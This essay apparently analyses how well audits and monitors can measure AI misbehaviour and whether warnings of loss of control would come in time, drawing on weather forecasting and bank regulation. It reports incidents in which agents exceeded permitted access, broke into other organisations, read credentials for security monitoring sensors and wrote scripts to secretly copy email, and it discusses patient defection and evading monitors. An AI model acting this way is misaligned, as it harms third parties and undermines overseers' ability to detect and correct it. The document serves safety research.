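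A deeper problem with using Petri this way is that its auditor creates new conversations each time. In the worked example, auditors re-examine the same 10,000 tasks, so the number of cases can never exceed the number of times the model misbehaved. If Petri's auditor gets better at provoking a model, the model misbehaves more, and the score can keep rising above any rate that occurred in actual use. Slater and colleagues found that changing the auditor alone could move one model's average score by about three points.

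Anthropic could separate these effects with fairly little effort. It could have the newest judge grade the old conversations, to show how much the grading had changed, and have the old judge grade new conversations, to show the effect of the new auditor. Until someone does this, the system cards are weak evidence that earlier audits missed something, and they don't show how much. The scores also show no sign of levelling off. Johnston doesn't expect Petri scores in general to level off soon, because new versions may add situations unlike anything the older models were used for. He predicts levelling off only for a representative set of tasks from each model's own time.

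### False positives

A new audit can also report more cases because it mistakes more honest work for misbehaviour. Model A in the example did 9,500 tasks honestly. If the second audit wrongly flagged 83 of them, or about 0.9%, those errors would account for all the extra cases it seemed to find. The levelling-off would then reflect the audit's error rate as much as the model's behaviour.

Johnston's condition partly deals with this by requiring broad agreement that the newly discovered behaviour is undesirable. This problem is probably the easiest to manage, because someone can check whether each new flag is fair but can't check the cases that an audit missed.

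In a small check of Lim and Neo's AI judges, a reviewer assessed 30 of their audits without seeing the judges' verdicts. The reviewer agreed with two of the judges in all 18 cases that were clear enough to decide. The reviewer agreed in 7 cases out of 10 with the third judge, which checked whether agents had changed files when the user had only asked a question. By the reviewer's standard, only about 55% of that judge's flags were correct. All three disagreements were about edits to comments or notes. The reviewer treated these edits as harmless, but the written rules counted them as changes, and Lim and Neo side with the rules.

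Some apparent false positives are disagreements about what to count, which more careful reading won't resolve. This will be an even bigger problem in AI research. If an AI system chooses a poor way to train its successor, experts may disagree about whether it was sabotage or an honest mistake. Slater and colleagues' three AI judges reached only moderate agreement on far simpler behaviour, with scores of 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

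### Catching the wrong sample

Johnston argues that monitors that caught only a random 10% of misbehaviour would still give a good picture of what kinds there are and whether the total is growing. He recognises that the difficulty is that some kinds are harder to catch than others.

Suppose 4% of an AI system's work is crude misbehaviour, of which monitors catch 60%, and 1% is subtle misbehaviour, of which they catch 10%. The true rate is 5%, but the reported rate is 2.5%. If crude misbehaviour then falls to 2% and subtle misbehaviour rises to 3%, the true rate stays at 5% while the reported rate falls to 1.5%. The company would announce an improvement even though subtle misbehaviour, the more worrying kind, had tripled.

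Developers could cause this shift without meaning to, because they fix the failures they can see. Retrospective audits would eventually reveal it, as later tools found more of the subtle cases in the newer model than in the older one. Johnston expects coverage to be weakest for the leading models on problems they have only just become able to solve, which is also where AI development will increasingly take place. This claim can be tested, since later audits should find the most additional cases on those problems.

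### Patient defection

The hardest case is an AI system that behaves like an honest one except when it has a rare chance to gain a lot with little risk of being caught. If it misbehaves once in a million tasks on average, a set of 10,000 preserved tasks would have only about a 1% chance of containing an example. Auditors would need to check about three million tasks without finding an incident to be 95% sure that the rate was below one in a million.

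Johnston regards waiting for an opening to defect as uncooperative, so a sufficiently mature audit should flag a system that does this even if it never finds one. He also argues that a fixed amount of hidden misbehaviour is tolerable and that the danger comes from growth. If patient defectors spread deliberately, cooperative people and AI systems would probably discover the method first because they have far more resources. If training unintentionally favoured patient defectors, audits of old models would take longer and longer to level off, which would at least show that the monitoring was failing.

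These are good reasons to think that patient defection would be difficult to sustain in a world where nearly all AI work is cooperative. They are weaker as a guarantee:

- To flag the waiting, auditors would have to read a model's intentions. They can mostly see its actions and whatever it writes down, and the second source may be getting less informative.
- A fixed amount of hidden misbehaviour is tolerable only if no single act can do decisive harm. That may be true today, but it becomes less true as people hand AI systems more responsibility.
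- Slower levelling-off appears only if auditors catch the defectors in the end. If no audit ever recognises them, the curve flattens on schedule and gives a true rate that is too low.

Cybersecurity has the same problem. EleutherAI reports that the share of breaches that organisations detect themselves has stayed near 43% for a decade, while the time to detection fell from about 205 days to 11. Both figures include only breaches that someone eventually discovered, so even much faster detection doesn't show how many intrusions nobody noticed.

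### What would settle the question

The most direct way to learn what an audit misses is to plant misbehaviour and see whether the auditors find it. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with ordinary ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs without wrongly accusing either of the two harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. Repeating the exercise with models that try to hide it would give a much better estimate of observability, for which Johnston currently has to rely on evidence from other settings.

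Planted cases would also help check retrospective audits. If the curve for an old model implies that the first audit caught half of its misbehaviour, the same audit should catch about half of the planted cases of similar difficulty. Suppose the two estimates agreed, human reviewers confirmed most of the new flags, and newer audits were still finding new problems in newer models. There would then be a strong case that people knew the true rate of ordinary misbehaviour, though only for models that were already a year or two old. If the audits missed most of the planted saboteurs, the flat curve would give only a lower limit on the true rate.

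To detect a model that waits for a rare chance to defect, auditors have to stage that chance themselves. Google DeepMind has tried this by setting traps in its internal code. To check that the traps work, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hidden goals, such as winning legal personhood for language models, and it schemed more often in every trap. The traps can therefore catch a model that has a motive and doesn't suspect a test. A model that passes up the chance may be honest, or it may have judged that the chance wasn't real or wasn't worth the risk. To tell these apart, auditors would need to know what the model believed about its situation, and the best classifiers for that are still far from reliable.

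## Would a warning come in time?

The most reliable way to measure misbehaviour, the retrospective audit, describes models that are already a year or two old. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly things could go wrong. A warning comes in time only if

time to measure + time to decide + time to act < lead time

The lead time here starts with the first sign that somebody could have acted on, even if nobody has noticed it yet.

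### How much time the forecast allows

EleutherAI's model measures time by growth in AI work, so Johnston has to assume how quickly AI work doubles to get dates. At his central estimate of five months, AI work reaches parity with human work about a year after the model's starting point in July 2026. The central path crosses the 10% high-risk line about 1.4 years after parity, then rises more slowly and doesn't pass 20% until more than five years after parity.

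Most simulated futures that fail do so faster. The table shows how long after parity the uncooperative share crosses each threshold. It includes simulated runs only if they end above 20%. The three-month and seven-month columns convert the same paths using Johnston's shortest and longest doubling times (arithmetic).

| Crossing | AI work relative to human work | 3-month doubling | 5-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
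|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest tenth of runs pass 20% | About equal | Around parity | Around parity | Around parity |
| Fastest quarter of runs pass 20% | Up to 2 times | Within 3 months | Within 5 months | Within 7 months |
| Median run passes 20% | 10 times | 10 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| Central path passes 10% | 10 times | 10 months | 17 months | 23 months |
| Slowest quarter of runs pass 20% | Over 200 times | Over 23 months | Over 3 years | Over 4 years |

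About 57% of all runs end above 20%, so the fastest quarter of these make up roughly one in seven of all runs. A warning system too slow for them could still be worth having, but it would have a large gap in its coverage.

The three-month column is probably too generous, because fixing might not speed up along with AI.

By these figures, waiting for better evidence would shorten the warning. The more reliable reading comes when AI does five times as much work as people, almost a year after parity. On the central path, that leaves five months before the 10% line instead of 17 (arithmetic). More than a quarter of the runs that end above 20% would already have crossed that line by then.

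Parity may also come sooner than the one year assumed in the model. A calculation from METR's central estimate, which is very uncertain, puts it about three months away at Anthropic.

Johnston finds no single moment at which people keep or lose control, so none of these crossings is a point of no return. A company might still recover after passing the 10% line, and a very capable system might do decisive harm while uncooperative work was still rare. The model is therefore more useful for showing how quickly conditions could change than for setting a deadline.

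### The sudden turn in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a much more abrupt failure. A fictional American company builds Agent-3, which often falls short of what its developers want but doesn't work against them. The company then builds Agent-4, which does work against them. Johnston estimates from the story that AI work grows about sevenfold between the two, in four to six months. That works out to a doubling every six to nine weeks.

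People in the story get a warning. Staff notice that the AI seems to be sabotaging alignment research, and somebody leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A Chinese competitor is only a few months behind when a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down, switch to a safer design and keep control.

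In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained that even the good ending relies on luck. The company has only a few months to test whether its repairs worked. The team tried for a while to write a version in which alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but couldn't make the politics realistic. So the committee's time is limited by how close the rival is as well as by the AI, and a better monitor wouldn't have given the committee more time.

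The scenario differs from Johnston's forecast mainly in leakage, the accidental production of uncooperative AI. Johnston holds leakage constant at about 6% in his forecast, but he had to raise it suddenly to 90% to reproduce the scenario. Keeping the uncooperative share near 10% would then take about 30 times as much monitoring and fixing, compared with about three times as much monitoring on his central path.

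The story's good ending supplies roughly that much. Johnston estimates that the company slows AI progress to a tenth of its previous pace and puts ten times as much into safety. If returns diminish so that ten times the investment gives about three times the results, the two changes multiply to about 30. Johnston calls the match surprising but warns that leakage of 80% or 99% would give very different answers, and that nothing in the story clearly supports one of these values over the others.

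He thinks leakage changes too little in his model and too much in *AI 2027*, which seems fair. The 17 months on his central path therefore depend on an assumption he doesn't fully believe. Nobody has good evidence about how leakage changes as AI becomes more capable, so the people running a warning system can't count on having more than a year.

### Why a sudden failure might be easier to see

A sudden failure leaves less time, but it should be more visible, because evasion needs time to catch up. In this invented example, two paths start and end in the same place:

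| Stage | Sudden: true rate × share caught | Sudden: observed | Slow: true rate × share caught | Slow: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% × 50% | 2.5% | 5% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 50% × 40% | 20% | 12.5% × 20% | 2.5% |
| End | 50% × 5% | 2.5% | 50% × 5% | 2.5% |

On the sudden path, the observed rate rises sharply and then falls as evasion catches up, a pattern Johnston calls a hump. On the slow path, evasion keeps pace throughout, so the observed rate stays flat. Johnston's example of a slow path requires monitors to be catching only about 7% of misbehaviour today, well below the 30% he considers the lowest plausible value. A completely invisible failure is therefore possible in the model but unlikely.

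The hump would not last long. In Johnston's equations, evasion moves halfway to its new level in about one doubling of AI work (arithmetic). That is five months at his central estimate but only six to nine weeks at the pace of *AI 2027*. Auditors who measured every six months could miss the hump.

The hump might not appear at all if a new model could already evade monitors when first deployed. Astra's better control of its written reasoning suggests that some of this ability comes from training rather than from practice during deployment. A model that became uncooperative and harder to monitor in the same training run would produce a smaller hump.

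The falling side of a hump is also easy to misread, because successful repairs produce the same decline. Most of the incidents on OpenAI's public list date from May or June 2026. That could be the start of a hump, but the company tightened its controls in July and August, which would prevent some later incidents.

### Volatility

Johnston's main simulations also leave out bad luck. For example, uncooperative AI might find a new way to spread that works well for a few months, until somebody blocks it.

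In an exploratory test, he let leakage and self-propagation vary over time. With moderate variation, the share of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to 29%, or to 25% if occasional very large swings were possible. With high variation, it fell to 27%, or to 20% with those swings. Variation lowers the share because a few unusually dangerous months could lead to a permanent loss of control, and unusually safe months add too little lasting safety to offset that.

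A burst of self-propagation could use up most of the lead time before the next scheduled reading. The size of the effect is uncertain because the model can't represent a discrete loss of control and Johnston had no data on how much these rates vary.

### How quickly people responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about the other side of the inequality. The last column shows the lag between each event and its disclosure. A dash means that press accounts give no clear date or response.

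| Incident | Event | Company found out | Public found out | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | April–July | — | 30 July | — | 3–4 months from the first |
| Google model breaks into three companies during a test | May | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI agent accesses an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | — | — | — | — |
| OpenAI model takes hospital data from a government website | June | By September | Mid-October | Blocked live internet access in training and tests; extended monitoring | 3½–4½ months |
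| OpenAI model spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October | — | About 110 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Stopped the evaluation on 20 July and all work with the main model on 25 July | 5–10 days |
| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | July | — | 9 October | — | 70–100 days |
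| OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | 20 September | Same day, it seems | By 25 September | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | Up to 5 days |

The rows vary in quality. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* gives only the months of the Google and Medicare cases. The Medicare case could also be the same as the hospital data case, because OpenAI hasn't named the website involved in the latter. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the date of Anthropic's July disclosure, and Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, gives the date of the October one. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) listed companies that had admitted similar breaches. The list included Anthropic and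 Meta but not Google, which suggests that Google's case took at least three months to come out.

The Hugging Face attack has the shortest lag of the summer cases, but the table flatters OpenAI because it starts with the break-in. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
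- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** A second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
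- **17 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the newly announced attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19–20 July:** A third alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

The discovery came 55 days after the first of these signs. The alarms worked and people looked into them within days, so most of the delay was in recognising that the signs were serious enough to justify stopping. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. Much as at OceanGate, staff had readings but no rule about which ones required them to stop.

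The delay also gave the agents time to weaken OpenAI's monitoring. According to Axios, they read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

Nobody was monitoring the models in the wallet and hospital cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they had permission or were acting ethically, then went ahead. This evidence existed from the start, but OpenAI didn't discover the wallet case until September. An AI grader assessed the hospital task but didn't consistently flag the problem. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards.

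### The pauses

OpenAI responded much faster to the July attack. Five days after the discovery, it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs were still on hold, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

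In September, OpenAI paused training on the day of the incident. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems and repaired the flaws they found. The September incident was much less serious than the July one but got a faster response, presumably because the company was still alarmed by what had happened in July. Its responses may slow again as that alarm fades.

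Outsiders had to wait longer for other information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

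### Comparing the two sides

Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, compiled a larger sample of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. If AI work doubles every five months, it grows by about 38% in 70 days and by about 65% in the 110 days that the wallet case took.

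Responding to a warning also takes time. A company can pause in a day, but known misbehaviour currently takes about four months to halve. Even if every new system were cooperative, old systems would still do some of the work, and the uncooperative share would take about three months to halve at the model's turnover rate (arithmetic).

If governments or other companies had to learn about a problem from a public disclosure, the 70-day delay and four months of repairs would take more than six months, before any time to decide. On the central path, 17 months pass between parity and the 10% line, which leaves ten months for the decision. The fastest quarter of failing runs pass 20% within five months of parity, so the response would come too late. A company that reacted to its own monitors as quickly as OpenAI did in September might just respond in time.

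So a warning at parity would probably come in time on the central path, but not on the fast paths unless the company acted before outsiders knew. The warning would also have to be based on measures that are faster but less reliable than retrospective audits.

### What these cases can't show

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused an outage and left detailed records of their reasoning, and Hugging Face caught them independently. A system trying to stay hidden would avoid causing outages or leaving such records, so the lag before anyone noticed it could be much longer, or nobody might notice it at all.

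Some incidents also become public only because outsiders find them. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking, according to MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026).

The lags seem to be getting shorter. OpenAI disclosed an incident from 6 October within ten days. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, it reported that an agent had written scripts a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. But recent incidents that take four months to come to light are still unknown, so the latest known cases will always look quick. The summer's lags may also be unusually long, because OpenAI found many of those incidents when it searched its old records after the July attack.

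A break-in is also much easier to act on than a trend. OpenAI paused because its agents had entered another company's computers. On Johnston's central path, the warning sign at parity would be a rise in observed misbehaviour from 2.5% to about 2.9%. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows how long a company would take to respond to a rise that small.

### Gaining more time

Johnston suggests that companies use older, better-understood models to build AI and keep the newest ones for other tasks. Auditors would then have longer to study a model before it could influence its successors. In the previous section's example, auditors given ten more months find four fifths of a model's misbehaviour instead of half.

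The policy would slow AI development only a little now, but the slowdown would grow as AI did more of the work. Suppose a model from five months ago does half as much useful work as the latest one. While AI adds only 20% to what people do, using the older model would slow development by about 8%. The slowdown would reach 25% when AI did as much work as people, and 45% when it did ten times as much. Companies would therefore feel the most pressure to abandon the policy when it mattered most. The policy also wouldn't help against a flaw that later audits miss.

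Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a milder version of this. On the same assumptions, auditors would find 57–60% of the misbehaviour by the end of that wait, compared with about 52% after Anthropic's planned 14-day wait and 50% with no wait (arithmetic). A short wait could still catch obvious incidents of the kind a company discovers within days.

Slowing AI development would give more time and could also change the outcome. If AI work grew half as fast while monitoring and fixing continued at their present monthly pace, the central path would settle at about 8% uncooperative work instead of 25% (arithmetic). The slowdown would have to last and exclude the AI systems that do the monitoring. OpenAI's two pauses, about 25 days in total, would have delayed parity by less than a month even if they had stopped all growth in AI work everywhere.

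## How a warning could guide decisions

Even a timely warning is useless if people would have done the same thing without it. Weather forecasters have studied this problem for decades, because many people use the same forecast to make different decisions. Their method also works for AI, with some adjustments.

### When to act on a forecast

Suppose a frost would destroy a fruit grower's crop, worth $100,000, and running heaters for $10,000 would save it. The grower should run the heaters whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. Below that, they cost more than the average loss they prevent. In general, acting makes sense when

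p > C / L

where p is the probability of the harmful event, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting prevents. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain this rule to users of European weather forecasts. They add that a forecast has no value in itself and gains it only by influencing decisions.

The ratio C/L, or cost ratio, differs from person to person. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of rain forecast for Europe in the summer of 2014. One gave a single best guess. The other, an ensemble, ran many versions of the forecast and used the share that predicted rain as a probability. For people with very high or very low cost ratios, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often it usually rains. The ensemble helped a much wider range of people because each could apply their own threshold. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from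 the US weather agency NOAA, likewise explains that people with a lot to lose should act on small chances.

An AI warning system should publish odds as well as sound an alarm, because a company deciding whether to inspect its monitoring and a government deciding whether to halt AI development need different thresholds for acting.

### What the simulated alarm would change

EleutherAI's simulated futures show how useful an alarm could be if it sounds when observed misbehaviour is above today's level. At parity, the estimated chance of a good outcome falls from 35% to 29% if the alarm sounds and rises to 60% if it doesn't.

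These figures are enough to work out how often the alarm sounds. If it sounds in a fraction x of futures, then

0.29x + 0.60(1 − x) = 0.35

which gives x ≈ 0.81. Of every 100 futures, about 81 set off the alarm, and 57 of those end badly. There are 65 bad futures in total, so the alarm's hit rate is 57/65, or about 88%. The alarm also sounds in about 23 of the 35 good futures, a false-alarm rate of about 67%. The same steps give the figures for five times parity (arithmetic):

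| | Parity | Five times parity |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 67% | 49% |
| Chance of a bad outcome after an alarm | 71% | 78% |
| Chance of a bad outcome without an alarm | 40% | 21% |
| Cost ratios at which the reading changes the decision | 0.40–0.71 | 0.21–0.78 |

At parity, the chance of a bad outcome is 40% if the alarm is silent and 71% if it sounds. The alarm therefore changes the decision only for people whose cost ratio is between 0.40 and 0.71. Someone with a ratio of 0.3 should act whether or not it sounds, and someone with a ratio of 0.8 shouldn't act in either case.

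Most of those people would have acted anyway, because the chance of a bad outcome with no reading at all is 65%, which justifies any response with a cost ratio below 0.65. For cost ratios between 0.40 and 0.65, the reading changes the decision only if the alarm stays silent, which would lead people to call off a response. A sounding alarm starts a new response only for ratios between 0.65 and 0.71. At parity, this alarm works mainly as an all-clear, and a poor one, since 40% of the futures in which it stays silent still end badly.

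According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a forecast is most valuable to someone whose cost ratio equals the usual frequency of the event. For that person, the forecast provides a share of a perfect forecast's value equal to its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. For the simulated alarm, that share is about 21% at parity and 44% at five times parity (arithmetic).

### Where the simple rule breaks down

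In *Predictability and Economic Value*, Richardson calls the cost-loss model a useful introduction with obvious limitations. For AI, the model's most important assumption is that acting prevents the whole loss. If a response prevents only half the loss, the cost ratios in the table halve, and the reading at parity matters when the cost ratio is between 0.20 and 0.36 (arithmetic).

This also affects whether to wait for the better reading. For someone with a cost ratio of 0.65, waiting until five times parity is no longer worthwhile if the delay makes the response about 9% less effective (arithmetic). A 9% loss seems easy to reach, because uncooperative AI would have most of a year to spread during that delay.

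A bad outcome in the simulations, where the uncooperative share ends above 10%, is also less drastic than a takeover. If one in five of those futures led to a takeover, the chance of takeover at parity would be about 14% after an alarm and 8% without one. The reading would then change the decision only for responses that do between 8% and 14% as much harm as a takeover would. Nobody knows whether one in five is the right figure, and it can't be estimated from the model.

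The rule also assumes that people know how reliable the forecast is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* describes a model in which people learn from experience whether to use a forecast. They benefit less than the rule implies, and the gap is largest when the cost ratio and the forecast's skill are both moderate, as they are here. The problem would be worse for AI takeover, because people could learn only from false alarms.

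### Green, orange and red

Johnston would rather use his model to keep a good situation good than to predict how everything will turn out. He sketches three zones for this purpose:

| Zone | State of AI development | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Takeover risk is low, measurements are healthy and there is margin to spare | Stay here |
| Orange | Risk is still low and people can still measure it, but development has drifted out of green | Change policy to get back to green |
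| Red | A guarantee has failed, because risk is too high or the measurements are deteriorating | Act on any sign of it, but don't count on seeing one |

The orange zone gives people time to react, so it must be at least wide enough to cover the drift that happens while they measure, decide and act, plus the measurement error.

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises from about 6% at parity to 10% some 17 months later, or nearly a quarter of a percentage point a month. If disclosure and repairs take just over six months, as recent experience suggests, and the decision takes another three, the share would rise by about 2.2 points in that time. By this rough calculation, orange has to begin at about 7.8% if red begins at 10%.

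Auditors can't see the true share, however. If monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, development enters the orange zone when the observed rate reaches 3.9%. If they catch only 30%, the lowest figure Johnston considers plausible, the threshold works out to 2.3%, which is below today's observed rate of 2.5%. So even if the model's assumptions hold, nobody can currently say with confidence that AI development is in the green zone. Better estimates of how much misbehaviour monitors catch would probably help more here than better estimates of misbehaviour itself.

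Johnston does not guarantee what the system will show once the true state is red. Uncooperative AI might then be strong enough to corrupt the measurements, so the display could still show green.

This is why people need to know that they weren't already in red when they switched the system on. If the system can't reliably recognise red once it has begun, they have to establish this some other way, for instance by testing auditors with planted sabotage. After that, each healthy reading supports the next one, because it shows that cooperative AI still controlled the monitoring when auditors took the reading. If this chain breaks even once, later green readings are weak evidence.

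A sudden jump in leakage, as in *AI 2027*, could break the model by moving development from green to red between two readings. Johnston says people should keep looking for such failures and refining the model until they trust it. That is reasonable for a research project, but a government couldn't rely on the zones until somebody had done that work.

### How bank regulators use a warning

Bank regulators already run a system with some of these features. Banks have to hold capital, which is money from their owners that absorbs losses. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have also been able to require extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, when lending grows dangerously fast.

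Their main guide is the credit-to-GDP gap. Regulators add up what households and companies owe, divide it by the size of the economy, and compare the result with its long-term trend. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) converts the gap into a suggested buffer:

- If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the suggested buffer is zero.
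- Between 2 and 10 points, it rises in a straight line.
- Above 10 points, it is 2.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are.

For example, if debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, chose these thresholds by weighing the past banking crises a threshold would have missed against its false alarms. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014), explain that the data can show which trade-offs are available but not which is best. A policymaker who mainly fears missing a crisis will choose a lower threshold than one who mainly fears restricting banks unnecessarily.

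They also want a good indicator to give its signal early enough for people to act, to stay steady rather than keep switching on and off, and to be understandable to policymakers. The Basel Committee wants the signal at least two to three years before a crisis. Observed AI misbehaviour would be an unsteady signal, judging by how sharply OpenAI's measured deception rate rose and fell between successive models.

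### How well the credit gap has worked

The credit gap has a decent but far from perfect record. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012, and the credit gap was the best at predicting banking crises two to five years ahead. The share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt did better at shorter range.

In emerging economies, the gap was only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting crises more than three years ahead, although there were at most ten crises to test it on. In the Netherlands, it signalled danger from 1998 to 2004 and then stopped, four years before the crisis. A long boom had raised the trend, so high debt no longer looked unusual. AI auditors could make the same mistake if they compared each model with recent ones and gradually began to treat a high rate of misbehaviour as normal.

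Others have reached mixed conclusions. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the gap gave good advance warning of past banking trouble in the UK, but they caution that this doesn't guarantee future success. In slides favouring a rival method, Karim (2013) reports that an approach by two of the gap's early proponents caught only three of nine crises in data it had not been fitted to. It missed the crises in the United States and Germany, among others. Kauko and Tolo (2020) used much longer data series and found that the best setting for calculating the trend was far from the one regulators had adopted.

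Even with dozens of real crises to learn from, economists were still arguing about the calibration a decade after regulators adopted it. The designers of a takeover alarm could test a threshold only on simulated futures.

Bank regulators can use a mediocre indicator because responding to it does little economic harm. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite estimates that each extra percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. These estimates imply that the full buffer would lower GDP by a quarter to half a point, far less than a banking crisis would. The indicator is not reliable enough to justify a drastic response such as closing all the banks.

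Regulators have also started to rely less on the warning. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that a growing number of countries require some buffer even when risks look neither high nor low. European authorities have suggested giving the credit gap less prominence, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*. If a protection imposes little burden, it makes sense to have it in place before any warning.

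### The possible responses

AI companies and governments could respond in a range of ways. EleutherAI thinks people currently compare these responses mostly by intuition, and that even a simple model can identify which ones change the outcome. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The last column shows where the uncooperative share would settle in Johnston's model, compared with 25% if nothing changes.

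| Response | Main cost | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| Triple monitoring | Computing power, staff time and more interruptions to honest work | Just under 10% |
| Fix known problems six times as fast | Engineers' time and the risk of careless fixes | About 10% |
| Double both monitoring and fixing | A mixture of the two | About 8% (arithmetic) |
| Build AI with models that are five months old | Slower progress, by about 25% at parity | About 10.5% (arithmetic) |
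| Let AI work grow half as fast | Delayed benefits and a possible loss of the lead to rivals | About 8% (arithmetic) |
| Let AI work grow a quarter as fast | The same, but more so | About 3% (arithmetic) |
| Halt AI development | Loss of most new benefits, and a regulator powerful enough to enforce it | Outside the model |

The figure for older models assumes that five extra months of auditing let monitors catch two thirds of misbehaviour instead of half, and that this advantage lasts. The figures for slower growth assume that monitoring and fixing continue at their current monthly pace.

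Doubling both monitoring and fixing works better than tripling monitoring alone, because each makes the other more useful. A company that wants to spend more on safety should probably split the extra money between the two.

Doubling both also has exactly the same effect as halving the growth of AI work, because the model's outcome depends only on how fast safety work proceeds relative to AI development. A company that would rather not slow down can, in principle, achieve the same safety by spending more on safety work.

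The safety investment needed may be much larger in practice. EleutherAI's recommendation to roughly triple it assumes that monitoring grows in proportion to spending, but when Johnston compared his model with *AI 2027*, he used an estimate in which results grow only with the square root of investment. On that estimate, tripling monitoring would take nine times the investment, and doubling both monitoring and fixing would take four times. Slowing down doesn't have these diminishing returns, so it becomes more attractive as companies use up the easy safety improvements.

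The model can't represent a halt, because its clock advances only when AI work grows. If growth stopped, the model would show no further repairs, even if auditors kept working for years. The closest it can come is a very long slowdown. The results above suggest that a halt could do a lot of good if monitoring and fixing continued.

The table also omits laws that make companies pay for harm or that require inspections. To include them, someone would first have to estimate how much extra monitoring or fixing such a law would produce, which the model doesn't do.

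The cost-loss rule needs a probability, an estimate of how well the response works, a cost and a loss. Johnston's model provides rough versions of the first two, but not the cost or the loss. It can therefore help a government choose between two ways of getting the uncooperative share below 10%, but it can't show that doing so is worth the money.

For the cheaper responses, this may not matter much. Suppose again that one in five bad futures leads to a takeover. Without any reading, the chance of takeover works out to 13%, so a response that prevented most of the danger would be worthwhile even if it cost nearly 13% of what a takeover would destroy. Extra monitoring surely costs less than that, so, like the basic bank buffer, it doesn't need to wait for an alarm. Even someone who thinks these odds are ten times too high should probably support it.

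EleutherAI also recommends that companies and governments build the ability to change course quickly. It thinks this recommendation is more robust than its estimate of how much to invest, because it depends less on the model's inputs. Building this ability means arranging in advance who receives a warning, what they can stop, and how they would stop it. These arrangements are useful under almost any view of the risk, and they shorten the response time that determines how wide the orange zone has to be.

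### Binding triggers or judgement

A binding trigger requires a particular response whenever an indicator crosses a threshold. The alternative is to let officials or company managers decide at the time.

Bank regulators chose a compromise in which every country calculates the credit gap the same way and publishes it, but national authorities decide what to do about it. They are supposed to review the evidence at least every quarter and explain their decisions. The gap is just one of the 18 core indicators that the Bank of England, for example, looks at.

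Drehmann and Tsatsaronis acknowledge that a mechanical rule would help authorities resist political pressure, since raising the buffer during a boom annoys banks and borrowers when lending looks safe. But the gap also rises if GDP collapses, even when nobody is borrowing more, so a mechanical rule could force banks to hold more capital during a recession.

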